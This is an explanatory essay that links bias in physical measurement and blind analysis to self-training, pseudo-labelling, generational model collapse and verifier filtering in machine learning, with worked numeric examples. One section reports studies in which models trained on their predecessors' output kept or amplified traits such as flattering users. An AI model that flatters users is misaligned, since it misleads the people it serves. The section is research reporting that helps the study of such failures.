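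The values in SciPython's list therefore jumped within three years of the first X-ray result, instead of creeping upwards as Feynman described. The 1928 result may partly reflect Millikan's influence, since it used the new method and still matched the old value. The list has no measurements between 1917 and 1928 and includes only papers its compiler could obtain, so it can't rule out some bias.

### How often stated errors are too small

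In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, reprinted from 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff examined whether such misses were unusual. They counted a new result as a surprise if it fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter's *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999). If the stated errors are right, about 2% of results should be surprises. The blog Overcoming Bias reports that the figure was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of estimates, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

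In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) found the same problem in a much larger collection of measurements. Among measurements of physical constants, 7.8% of pairs disagreed by more than five times their combined error, which should happen less than once in a million pairs.

Error estimates that are too small do not by themselves show that experimenters steer towards an expected answer, since the experimenters may have overlooked some faults. Bailey's data contain a hint of steering, though. In particle physics, where experimenters usually know earlier results, 2.4% of pairs disagreed this badly, compared with 12% when laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. The laboratories and subjects also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jeng points to stronger evidence from Henrion and Fischhoff. They found that measurements of a ratio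 of two electrical standards, which experimenters knew should equal 1, clustered so tightly around 1 that the odds against it were 200 to 1.

Bokulich and Bocchi report that the physicists who took over Birge's work resisted the obvious remedy of stating larger margins of error, because large margins can hide the disagreements that help people find mistakes. If Birge had stated a margin of 20 km/s, it would have covered the true speed, but the new results would have seemed to agree with his.

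### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis removes the stopping rule by hiding the result until the experimenters have finished correcting it. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example, in which Frank Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio without knowing the exact size of one angle in his apparatus. He measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

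Physicists now often have a computer add a secret number to the result. If the number were 37, the apparatus with three faults would have shown 299,798, then 299,838, then 299,813. The experimenter could still see how much each repair changed the reading, but not which reading was closest to 299,776. He would need some other reason to stop making repairs, such as having finished a list of checks. For a fully blind analysis, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), the team must also agree to accept the result without changing any step after removing the secret number.

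Jeng describes a case in which blinding changed the result. William Fairbank's group measured the charges on small niobium spheres and found values of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge. These fitted the one-third charges that theory assigns to quarks, but other groups could not find free quarks. Fairbank's group then added a random number to the original data and redid the calculations without knowing the number's value. The charges came out as +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory.

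Golub objects that blinding can make faults harder to find. Physicists on KTeV, a particle-physics experiment, hid from themselves whether corrections were raising or lowering their result, and had to reveal this early to study their systematic errors properly. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) argues that hiding the answer does no harm, because a result's value contains no information about whether it is correct. This is too strong, since a measured speed of light of 200,000 km/s would certainly reveal a fault. But experimenters can limit how much they hide. A group in Irvine measuring gravity knew one of its masses only to within 1% until the analysis was complete, so gross faults would still have been visible.

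Blinding also doesn't correct a wrong input. Even if Millikan had hidden his result from himself until he finished the analysis, he could still have used the wrong value for the viscosity of air.

A recent measurement of the gravitational constant shows how blinding can help. Stephan Schlamminger, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, spent ten years on it while a secret number needed for the result was kept in a sealed envelope. According to The Debrief, he nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but then noticed a factor he had not accounted for and worked for two more years. In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues used the same balance as an earlier measurement at BIPM, with some modifications, and got a value 0.02% to 0.03% lower. The gap is several times larger than their stated error.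 Schlamminger did not know in 2022 whether his result matched the BIPM value, so the comparison could not have influenced his decision to keep working.

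## Classifiers trained on their own predicted labels

A classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, can leave its mistakes uncorrected if it trains on its own predictions, because its earlier guesses then serve as the right answers. Similarly, physicists who knew the accepted speed of light tended to stop correcting their apparatus once it gave that value.

Developers accept the risk of training a classifier on its own predictions because labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are cheap. A prediction used as if it were the true label is called a *pseudo-label*. Developers usually train a model on a few true labels, have it label the remaining examples, and keep its most confident predictions. They then train it again on the enlarged set and repeat the process. Versions of this procedure date from the 1960s.

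### Six points on a line

Suppose the examples are the numbers −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the task is to separate a low class from a high one. A few true labels have produced a starting boundary of 1.5. The program labels all six points, keeps every label, and moves the boundary midway between the averages of the two classes:

| Boundary | Labelled low | Average | Labelled high | Average | New boundary |
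|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −3, −2, −1, 1 | −1.25 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |

The program does the same calculation whether the true boundary is 0 or 1.5. If it is 0, the program corrected the point at 1, which had started in the wrong class. If it is 1.5, every label was right at the start and the program made one of them wrong.

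Any starting boundary between −3 and 3 ends up at 0. The boundary's final position depends on the gap in the middle of the points, and the true labels determine only which side counts as high. Self-training therefore helps if the classes divide at the gap, but we can't tell from the six numbers whether they do.

### How early mistakes become confident ones

*Confirmation bias* in self-training occurs when a model trains on its early mistakes as labels and so strengthens them. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat. If the pseudo-label is "cat", training pushes the 60% towards 100%, and the mistake looks more trustworthy in the next round. A *soft* pseudo-label records the 60%, which weakens the push.

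Tarvainen and Valpola's *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) separates the model that supplies the labels, the teacher, from the student that learns them. The teacher is a running average of the student's recent versions. Averaging smooths out errors that come and go during training, but it keeps any error that all the versions share.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured the harm from training on predicted labels using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A neural network received 500 labelled images and about 44,500 unlabelled ones. It trained on the labelled images for ten passes, then predicted soft labels (a probability for each class) for the rest and updated them after each remaining pass. By the end, it misclassified 52.44% of 5,000 held-out images. It also assigned higher confidence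 to its wrong predictions as training went on.

The network learned from batches of 100 images, and on average only about one image in each batch had a true label. Arazo and colleagues tried putting at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch. They also tried *mixup*, which blends two images and their labels, so that a picture made of 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. This discourages extreme confidence. The percentages of images misclassified were:

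| Method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Showing the network the same 500 labels more often helps because the pseudo-labels no longer outweigh the true ones, even though the repetition adds no new information. After further adjustments, the error on a separate test fell to 8.80%, compared with 43.64% for a network trained on the 500 labels alone, so the unlabelled images were very useful once the bias was controlled.

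The network also had outside information about how common each class was. CIFAR-10 contains equally many images of each class, and Arazo and colleagues penalised the network for predicting some classes more often than others. When they made this penalty weak and strongly rewarded the network for committing to a single class per image, the error reached 84%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

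Confirmation bias seems to set in early. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that it gets worse as true labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels help most at the start of training. The time between relabellings also matters, because a model that trains for longer on one set of pseudo-labels has more time to fit the wrong ones. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), models labelled speech for emotion and emphasis, and made new pseudo-labels after every 3, 10 or 50 passes through the data. With 50 passes, the F1 score (1 is perfect) of an emphasis model that started with true labels for 1% of the data fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

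### Filtering the labels

The oldest remedy is a confidence threshold. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a developer choosing a probability and discarding every pseudo-label below it. In the six-point example, distance from the boundary can serve as the measure of confidence. If the program ignores points less than 1 away from the boundary, it leaves out the points at 1 and 2 in the first round, and the boundary moves from 1.5 to 0.5, then to 0.25, where it stays. If the true boundary is 0, the filter removes the one wrong label before the program retrains on it, but if the true boundary is 1.5, the point at 1 still ends up in the wrong class.

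A threshold therefore removes errors the model is unsure about but not confident errors, which *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) lists as a particular danger when one class is rare or the new data differ from the old. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) proves that adding pseudo-labels can lower a classifier's error under some conditions. One condition is that the share of wrong pseudo-labels does not rise as their number grows, and checking this requires true labels.

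### Altered copies and second views

Other remedies bring in knowledge about the task. In one, the model labels a photograph and is then trained to give the same label to a cropped, recoloured or blurred copy. The methods Noisy Student and FixMatch combine strong alterations of this kind with pseudo-labels. The outside information is a person's judgement that the alteration does not change the right answer. A flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a model trained to ignore that rotation will learn to confuse the two digits.

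In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used two separate descriptions, or *views*, of each example. To find the home pages of university staff, one classifier uses the words on a page and another uses the words of the links to it. A link with the text "my advisor" probably points to a staff page, so the link classifier labels that page and the page classifier learns from its words. The page classifier labels pages for the link classifier in the same way.

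Their theorem requires that each view alone be enough to classify every page correctly, and that the views be independent once the page's class is known. Independence means that the link classifier's mistakes act as random noise in the page classifier's training labels. Suppose the phrase "research interests" appears on 50% of staff pages and 5% of others. Suppose also that 70% of the pages the link classifier labels as staff are staff pages, as are 10% of the pages it labels as something else. The phrase then appears on 36.5% of the first group and 9.5% of the second, so the mistakes weaken the pattern but do not reverse it. If the classes can also be learned from randomly corrupted labels, training on unlabelled pages can raise a weak classifier to any desired accuracy.

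Independence is a strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell thought it somewhat plausible, since different people write a page and the links to it, but added that their theorem made it look less plausible. With full independence, the unlabelled pages leave only four possible ways to sort them: the right one, its exact reverse, and two that put every page in the same class. Only a little information from the true labels is then needed to identify the right one, just as one outside fact can rule out the reversed answer key for a panel of graders. Real views usually share some errors. If the link classifier mistakes students' pages for staff pages, and students' pages list research interests as staff pages do, the page classifier will learn the same mistake.

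A weaker kind of second view can still be useful. David Yarowsky's program for telling whether "plant" meant a factory or a living thing relied on documents nearly always using such a word in only one sense. The program could therefore apply one confident label to the other uses in the same document, including some it would have got wrong from the surrounding words.

### When correct neighbours outvote the mistakes

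*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student model can become more accurate than the teacher model whose labels it learned. The theorem covers a student that matches the teacher's labels as well as it can while keeping its own predictions stable, so that small permitted changes to an example rarely change the label the student gives it.

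Two examples are neighbours if permitted changes can turn both into the same example. The classes must be well separated, so that permitted changes can move only a small share μ of the examples into another class. Each class must also be well connected, a property called *expansion*. Any small group of examples from a class, together with its neighbours in that class, must be at least c times as large as the group alone. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of every class, and c must be greater than 3.

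The proof works by counting the teacher's labels that a student contradicts. Suppose a class contains 1,000 pictures, the teacher mislabels 100 of them, and c is 6. To be stable, a student that repeats 50 of the mistakes must give the same wrong answers to the neighbours of those 50 pictures. The 50 and their neighbours number at least 300, and the teacher labelled at least 200 of these correctly. The student therefore contradicts at least 250 labels, made up of those 200 correct ones and the 50 wrong ones it did not copy. A student that gets everything right contradicts only the teacher's 100 mistakes, so it matches the pseudo-labels better.

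The argument stops working when the student repeats about 20 mistakes, because the group and its neighbours may then contain only 120 pictures, 100 of which could be mislabelled. The general result is

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where c is capped at 1 divided by the teacher's worst error rate in any class. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of every class, c is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the student is wrong on at most about 4.2%.

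The student gets no true labels beyond those that trained the teacher. The improvement comes from the shape of the classes and the choice of permitted changes. Neither the teacher's error rate nor the separation of the true classes can be determined from the pseudo-labels. Expansion is hard to check even with labels, because it concerns every picture that could occur, and the pictures in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues illustrated it with pictures from a generative model, which could supply as many intermediate ones as they needed.

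If the true boundary for the six points is 1.5, the classes are not separated. The points at 1 and 2 are close together but belong to different classes, while a wide gap splits the low class. A method that spreads labels between neighbours will then mislabel some points.

### When unlabelled data make a classifier worse

Researchers had seen unlabelled data do harm well before deep learning, and some blamed faulty numerical methods. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* (2003), showed that it can happen with perfect calculation. They studied a close relative of pseudo-labelling, in which a program looks for the statistical model that makes all the data, labelled and unlabelled, most probable. With a great deal of data, of which a share λ is labelled, the program in effect maximises

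λ × (fit to labelled examples) + (1 − λ) × (fit to unlabelled examples).

If the model's assumptions are correct, the same settings maximise both terms, and unlabelled data help by reducing random error. If the assumptions are wrong, the two terms can have their maxima at different settings. The labelled term measures how well the settings fit the examples together with their classes, whereas the unlabelled term measures how well they fit the way the examples cluster. As unlabelled data accumulate, λ shrinks and the program's settings increasingly fit the clusters, even if the clusters don't match the classes.

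The same thing happens with the six points. If the true boundary is 1.5 and the program has all six true labels, the midway rule puts the boundary at 0.625. This is already wrong, because the rule assumes that the boundary is halfway between the averages. Adding one unlabelled copy of each point moves the boundary further from 1.5, to 0.31, and adding ten copies moves it to 0.06. Adding labelled copies instead would leave it at 0.625.

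Cozman and colleagues found the effect in a standard data set called Adult. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the facts in each record are unrelated to one another once the class is known. Adding unlabelled records improved the classifier when it had 30 labelled ones, but made it worse with larger labelled sets. A classifier that performs poorly because it has few labels has more to gain from unlabelled data and less to lose. Labelled data nearly always help even though no classifier's assumptions are exactly right, so this weakness is specific to learning without labels.

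### How many rounds to run

*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022, revised 2026) is a more recent theoretical analysis of self-training over many rounds. It considers two round clouds of points, one for each class, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The classifier learns its starting boundary from true labels, and in every later round it trains only on pseudo-labels for new points.

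The best strategy depends on the number of rounds. With only a few, it pays to keep confident labels, treat them as nearly certain and make large changes. With many rounds, soft labels and very small changes work better. Let M measure how well the boundary is oriented, from 0 for a useless direction to 1 for the best one. In the limit of small changes,

dM/dt = C × M × (1 − M),

where t is training time and C is positive. An M of exactly 0 never changes, but anything above 0 grows towards 1. In a version that Takahashi solved exactly, an M of 0.10 rises to 0.23 after one unit of a natural time scale and to 0.94 after five.

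The classifier gains information from the two clouds of points. Each round of training shrinks its coefficients slightly, and in the exactly solved version they shrink least in the direction where the points are most spread out. In Takahashi's data, that direction is the line between the two clouds, which is also the direction that separates the classes. If the classes differed in some other direction, the same process would gradually erase what the classifier had learned from the true labels.

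A boundary with the right direction can still end up in the wrong place when one class is much more common than the other. The coefficients shrink while the constant that positions the boundary does not, until nearly every example falls on one side. Takahashi fixes the constant at the value learned from the true labels and gradually moves the pseudo-labels closer to 0 or 1. With both changes, self-training nearly matches training on true labels, even when one class makes up only 20% of the data. The calculations use a method from statistical physics with an unproved step, but they agree well with simulations.

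Shrinkage also limits self-training when a model predicts a number instead of a class. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies a linear model with more coefficients than training examples. The model first learns from noisy true labels, then repeatedly from its own predictions on fresh inputs. Each round has too few examples to determine all the coefficients, so the model loses some of the noise and some of the real pattern.

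Suppose a model has twice as many coefficients as examples, and its inputs vary 25 times as much in the direction of the signal as in any other. Each round halves the error inherited from the noisy labels and keeps about 96% of the signal. If the signal and the noise both have strength 1, the formulas of Wu and colleagues give a squared error of 1.07 at the start and 0.69, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.91 after each of the next four rounds, so it is best to stop after two. By the twentieth round, less than half of the signal remains.

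Wu and colleagues' early stopping is compatible with Takahashi's many rounds because shrinking every coefficient by the same factor makes predicted numbers too small but doesn't move a point across a boundary that runs through the middle of the data. A classifier with balanced classes can therefore tolerate shrinkage that would ruin a numerical prediction.

Self-training can also correct labels that people got wrong. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) works out how best to combine a model's predictions with the noisy labels it was given, and finds the method especially useful when the noise is high. Because the original labels are kept, later rounds of training still have a source of correction other than the model.

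Someone still has to choose the settings. Wu and colleagues estimate the best stopping point from the data, and prove that this method works for their linear model. Takahashi chose the settings that minimised the true error, which was possible because the theory specifies where the clouds are. A developer with real data would need some true labels to choose settings this way.

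## Models trained on their own outputs, generation after generation

A classifier that trains on its own labels still gets its photographs or web pages from the world, but a *generative* model, which produces text or images, can make the examples too. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, quality or variety tends to fall. This is *generational collapse*. Most papers call it "model collapse", but some also use that name for a failure within one training run, when a model's self-assigned reward rises while its accuracy falls.

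### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest generative model is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance to learn. Suppose the original data have mean 0 and variance 1. A program draws n values from them and fits a normal distribution to those values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the values most probable. It then draws n new values from the fitted curve and fits another normal distribution to those.

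The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own average. This tends to be too small, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round, so after t rounds it is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains on average after 100 rounds. Most runs keep less than that, and half keep less than about 13%. The average is higher because the variance happened to grow in a few runs.

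The mean also drifts, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by chance and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 rounds, its expected squared distance from 0 is 0.63, exactly the amount by which the variance has fallen. The last model therefore produces values that are too similar and usually centred in the wrong place.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the expected variance but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this correction and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The average variance across runs stays at 1 only because the variance grows enormously in a few of them.

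Rare cases disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, and if the centre has not moved, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the centre has dropped from 32% to 10%, and the share more than three away from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Shumailov and colleagues also explain how this loss happens with discrete items, such as words. An item with probability q is missing from a sample of M items with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. In a sample of 100 words, a word with a 20% share will almost certainly appear, but one with a 0.1% share will be missing about 90% of the time. A model that copies the sample's frequencies gives a missing word a probability of zero, so no later generation can bring it back, and words keep disappearing until only one is left.

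### The experiment with a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset and produced another.

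The experiment measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse when tested on real articles. In a second version, each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly, although these models trained for twice as many passes.

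Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth generation produced a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Later generations lost rare material as they produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability. They also introduced errors of their own, producing some text that the first model would never have generated.

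Small samples may not be the only cause. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that such methods over-represent common text even when the model is perfect.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and every generation's output. The difference is easiest to see in their analysis of linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's:

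| Models trained so far | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows forever | Grows forever | 1.64 |

Every generation adds fresh noise. If each generation's data replace the old data, the noise has its full effect each time. If all the data are kept, the i-th generation supplies only 1/i of them, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle column shows the error when the dataset is as large as under accumulation but comes entirely from the latest model. That error still grows without limit, so the size of the dataset does not explain the difference.

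The same pattern appeared in language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A model with 9 million parameters had a prediction loss of 1.82 in the first generation. With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, the loss fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation, possibly because the larger dataset meant more training steps. A purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one gave a loss of 2.18.

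OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were themselves synthetic. They still helped stabilize later models because they came from outside the loop. But such data only limit the damage. In the regression analysis, accumulating data across generations keeps the error below 1.64 times the first model's but never makes it lower than the first model's.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses became rare.

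Accumulation is closer to practice because developers keep old text when they collect new text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also calls mixing clean and synthetic data the more practically relevant case. But the bound of 1.64 assumes that every generation adds the same amount of data. If each generation adds more synthetic text than the last, the original data count for less.

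Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a harsher version, in which new human text arrives at every stage but the latest model rewrites all the older text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages, and performance declined. Their remedy is to skip tokens during training that the model already predicts with high confidence, since the model probably wrote many of them. They report that models could then tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data. In a bell-curve simulation, a confidence cutoff of 0.85 delayed the curve's narrowing, but 0.80 could make it widen without limit. Someone who had only the model's output could not tell which cutoff preserved the original variance.

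### Where a filter gets its information

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it. The program or person that accepts or rejects each item is a *verifier*, and what it can add depends on the information it has. If the bell-curve program keeps only values within two standard deviations of its own mean, it rejects 5% of the values but cuts the variance by 23%. After ten rounds, only 8% of the variance is left, even with unlimited samples. This filter uses only information the model already has, and it makes the collapse much faster.

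Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a verifier that has its own information, which may be wrong. They studied linear regression, but estimating a single average is enough to show how the process works. Suppose bags of seeds weigh 10 grams on average, and a model that has seen a few bags estimates 9.4. It generates weights scattered around 9.4 with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The verifier's own estimate is 10.3, and it accepts any weight within 2 grams of that. It rejects more of the low weights than the high ones, so the accepted weights average 9.65, which becomes the model's new estimate.

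With plenty of samples, the next three rounds give estimates of 9.81, 9.93 and 10.02. The last is almost exactly right, but further rounds raise the estimate to 10.3. Yi and colleagues prove that repeated training converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate. If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the truth. If it is slightly biased, early gains stop or reverse, and if it is badly biased, the model ends up worse than it began.

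A biased verifier can help in the short run by making the model's estimate depend less on the bags it happened to start with. With a different handful of bags, the model might have started at 10.6 instead of 9.4. One round of filtering moves these estimates closer together, to 10.53 and 9.65. If both starts are equally likely, the average squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.20, even though the verifier pulls both estimates towards the wrong value, 10.3. Filtering helps when it reduces the error from scatter by more than the verifier's bias adds.

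Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network, trained on 60,000 real digits to tell real images from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the generator trained on the 10% of its images that the verifier found most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. It had received information about thousands of digits it never saw, only through the verifier's choices of which images to accept or reject. Weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, gave smaller gains or made the generator worse.

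A model trained on verified data also inherits the gaps in the verifier's knowledge. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that can check synthetic data only against their own small datasets. The data they select reflect those datasets, and variety shrinks with each round. The most dependable verifiers apply rules that do not come from a sample of data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) contrasts the failure of closed loops with the success of training on mathematical proofs that a proof checker has accepted.

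### A verifier that knows the right answer

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, removed the verifier's bias. Their verifier compares each generated answer with the true value and accepts it if the difference is below a threshold. The strictest threshold is not always best, and the least random model does not always learn fastest.

Suppose the verifier in the seed example uses the correct answer, 10 grams, and accepts weights within half a gram of it. If the generated weights scatter by 1 gram, one round moves the estimate from 9.4 to 9.95. If they scatter by only 0.1 gram, it moves to 9.55, and progress almost stops once nearly every weight is accepted. The verifier can correct the model only if the model sometimes produces an answer better than its usual one.

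With many different questions, a model with little randomness has a further problem. The verifier mostly accepts questions the model already answers well, so training repeats what it knows. Yi and colleagues' analysis does not include this effect, because it fixes the set of inputs in advance. Sheen and Zhou draw the inputs at random, so their filter also changes which questions the model trains on. When the threshold is small compared with the randomness, and enough answers are accepted, one round multiplies the squared error inherited from the first model by roughly

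(threshold/randomness)⁴.

When the randomness is smaller than the threshold, and both are smaller than the model's typical error, that inherited error barely shrinks. Too much randomness is also harmful because the verifier then rejects most answers. A stricter threshold has the same effect. It can also raise the error when developers update only some of the model's coefficients, because errors in the fixed ones remain.

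Sheen and Zhou tested this on a model that predicts how similar people will judge two sentences to be, with human ratings as the verifier. Intermediate levels of threshold and randomness gave the best results. When they held the number of accepted examples constant, a strict threshold did best, which suggests that strictness had hurt mainly by leaving less data. In repeated training, the starting error shrinks by a constant factor each round if the threshold is small enough, until only sampling noise remains. The two analyses agree on where repeated training ends up, because this verifier's beliefs are centred on the truth.

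### Code models that approve their own programs

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared an outside filter with a model's own judgement. Four code-writing models each went through five rounds, training every time on 5,000 programs that the previous round had produced. One filter kept programs that compiled, meaning that Python could read them as valid code. Another kept the quarter that the model itself rated most highly. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at the first attempt, for two of the models:

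| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compiles | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |

Every version ended far below where it started. Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it writes, filtering by that score is the same as not filtering. Something close to this happened to Qwen2.5-Coder. In the last round, 32.0% of the programs it approved passed a test of whether they would run, compared with 33.4% of unfiltered programs and 89.8% of programs that compiled.

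Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Their results only partly support this, because the model's own rating did better than the compiler in three of the four rows above. Whether a program compiles doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it is weak evidence that the program solves the problem. A filter has to be independent of the model and also test for the right thing, and neither the compiler nor the model's rating met both conditions.

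### Do a model's habits grow stronger?

Besides losing information through collapse, models trained on their predecessors' output might exaggerate the traits they inherit. If one model flatters its users a little, for example, the next could flatter them more. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical style they call "bliss". (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families a trait by training them on examples of it, then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial strength in the fourth round or later.

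Traits mostly persisted or faded when each generation started from the original model and copied its predecessor's answers. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing. When the models copied free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

The exceptions did not recur reliably. Superstitious optimism grew in a model that had started from 24 examples but nearly disappeared in one that had started from 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same initial model with different random choices, and the optimism did not grow in any of them. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats.

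Copying on its own doesn't generally make a trait more common. If 30% of a model's answers show the trait, then on average 30% of the next model's training data will too. Chance shifts that share by about 8 percentage points in a sample of 30 answers, but by 1.4 points in a sample of 1,000. This probably explains some of the exceptions, which tended to occur in small samples. The experiments were small by industrial standards, with only 12 test questions per trait, so they can't rule out slow growth in much larger training runs.

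Traits did grow reliably under *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Roe and colleagues always preferred the latest model's answer to the original model's, to imitate users who like whatever is newest. This preference rewards whatever distinguishes the new model from the original, whether or not it makes the answer better, so each round pushes in the same direction. The answers remained fairly coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, though in some runs the sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth almost always disappeared, and in the one exception it stopped after the second round.

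## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer

Developers can train a language model by rewarding the answer it gives most often to each question, instead of always preferring the newest model's answers. This works surprisingly well on mathematics problems, at least for a while, even though the training uses no answer key.

Developers usually use *reinforcement learning* to teach models to reason. The model attempts each problem several times, a program rewards the attempts that reach the known answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known answer with a majority vote. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of those solutions, with a reward of 1 for each that gives the majority answer and 0 for the rest.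 The next time the problem comes up, the program takes a new vote among the updated model's solutions.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

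A trained model can even beat the majority vote of the model it started from. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 answers per problem from the original model on a set of competition problems. The majority answer was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answers, it could not have passed 50.8%, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

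### Wrong votes and accurate rewards

On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at first, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have produced. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's wrong answers being scattered. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 30, and ten solutions give 12 twice, 30 once and seven other answers once each. The program treats 12 as correct and gives the other answers a reward of 0. That is the correct reward for the seven scattered answers, since they are wrong too. Only three of the ten rewards are wrong, those for the two 12s and the 30.

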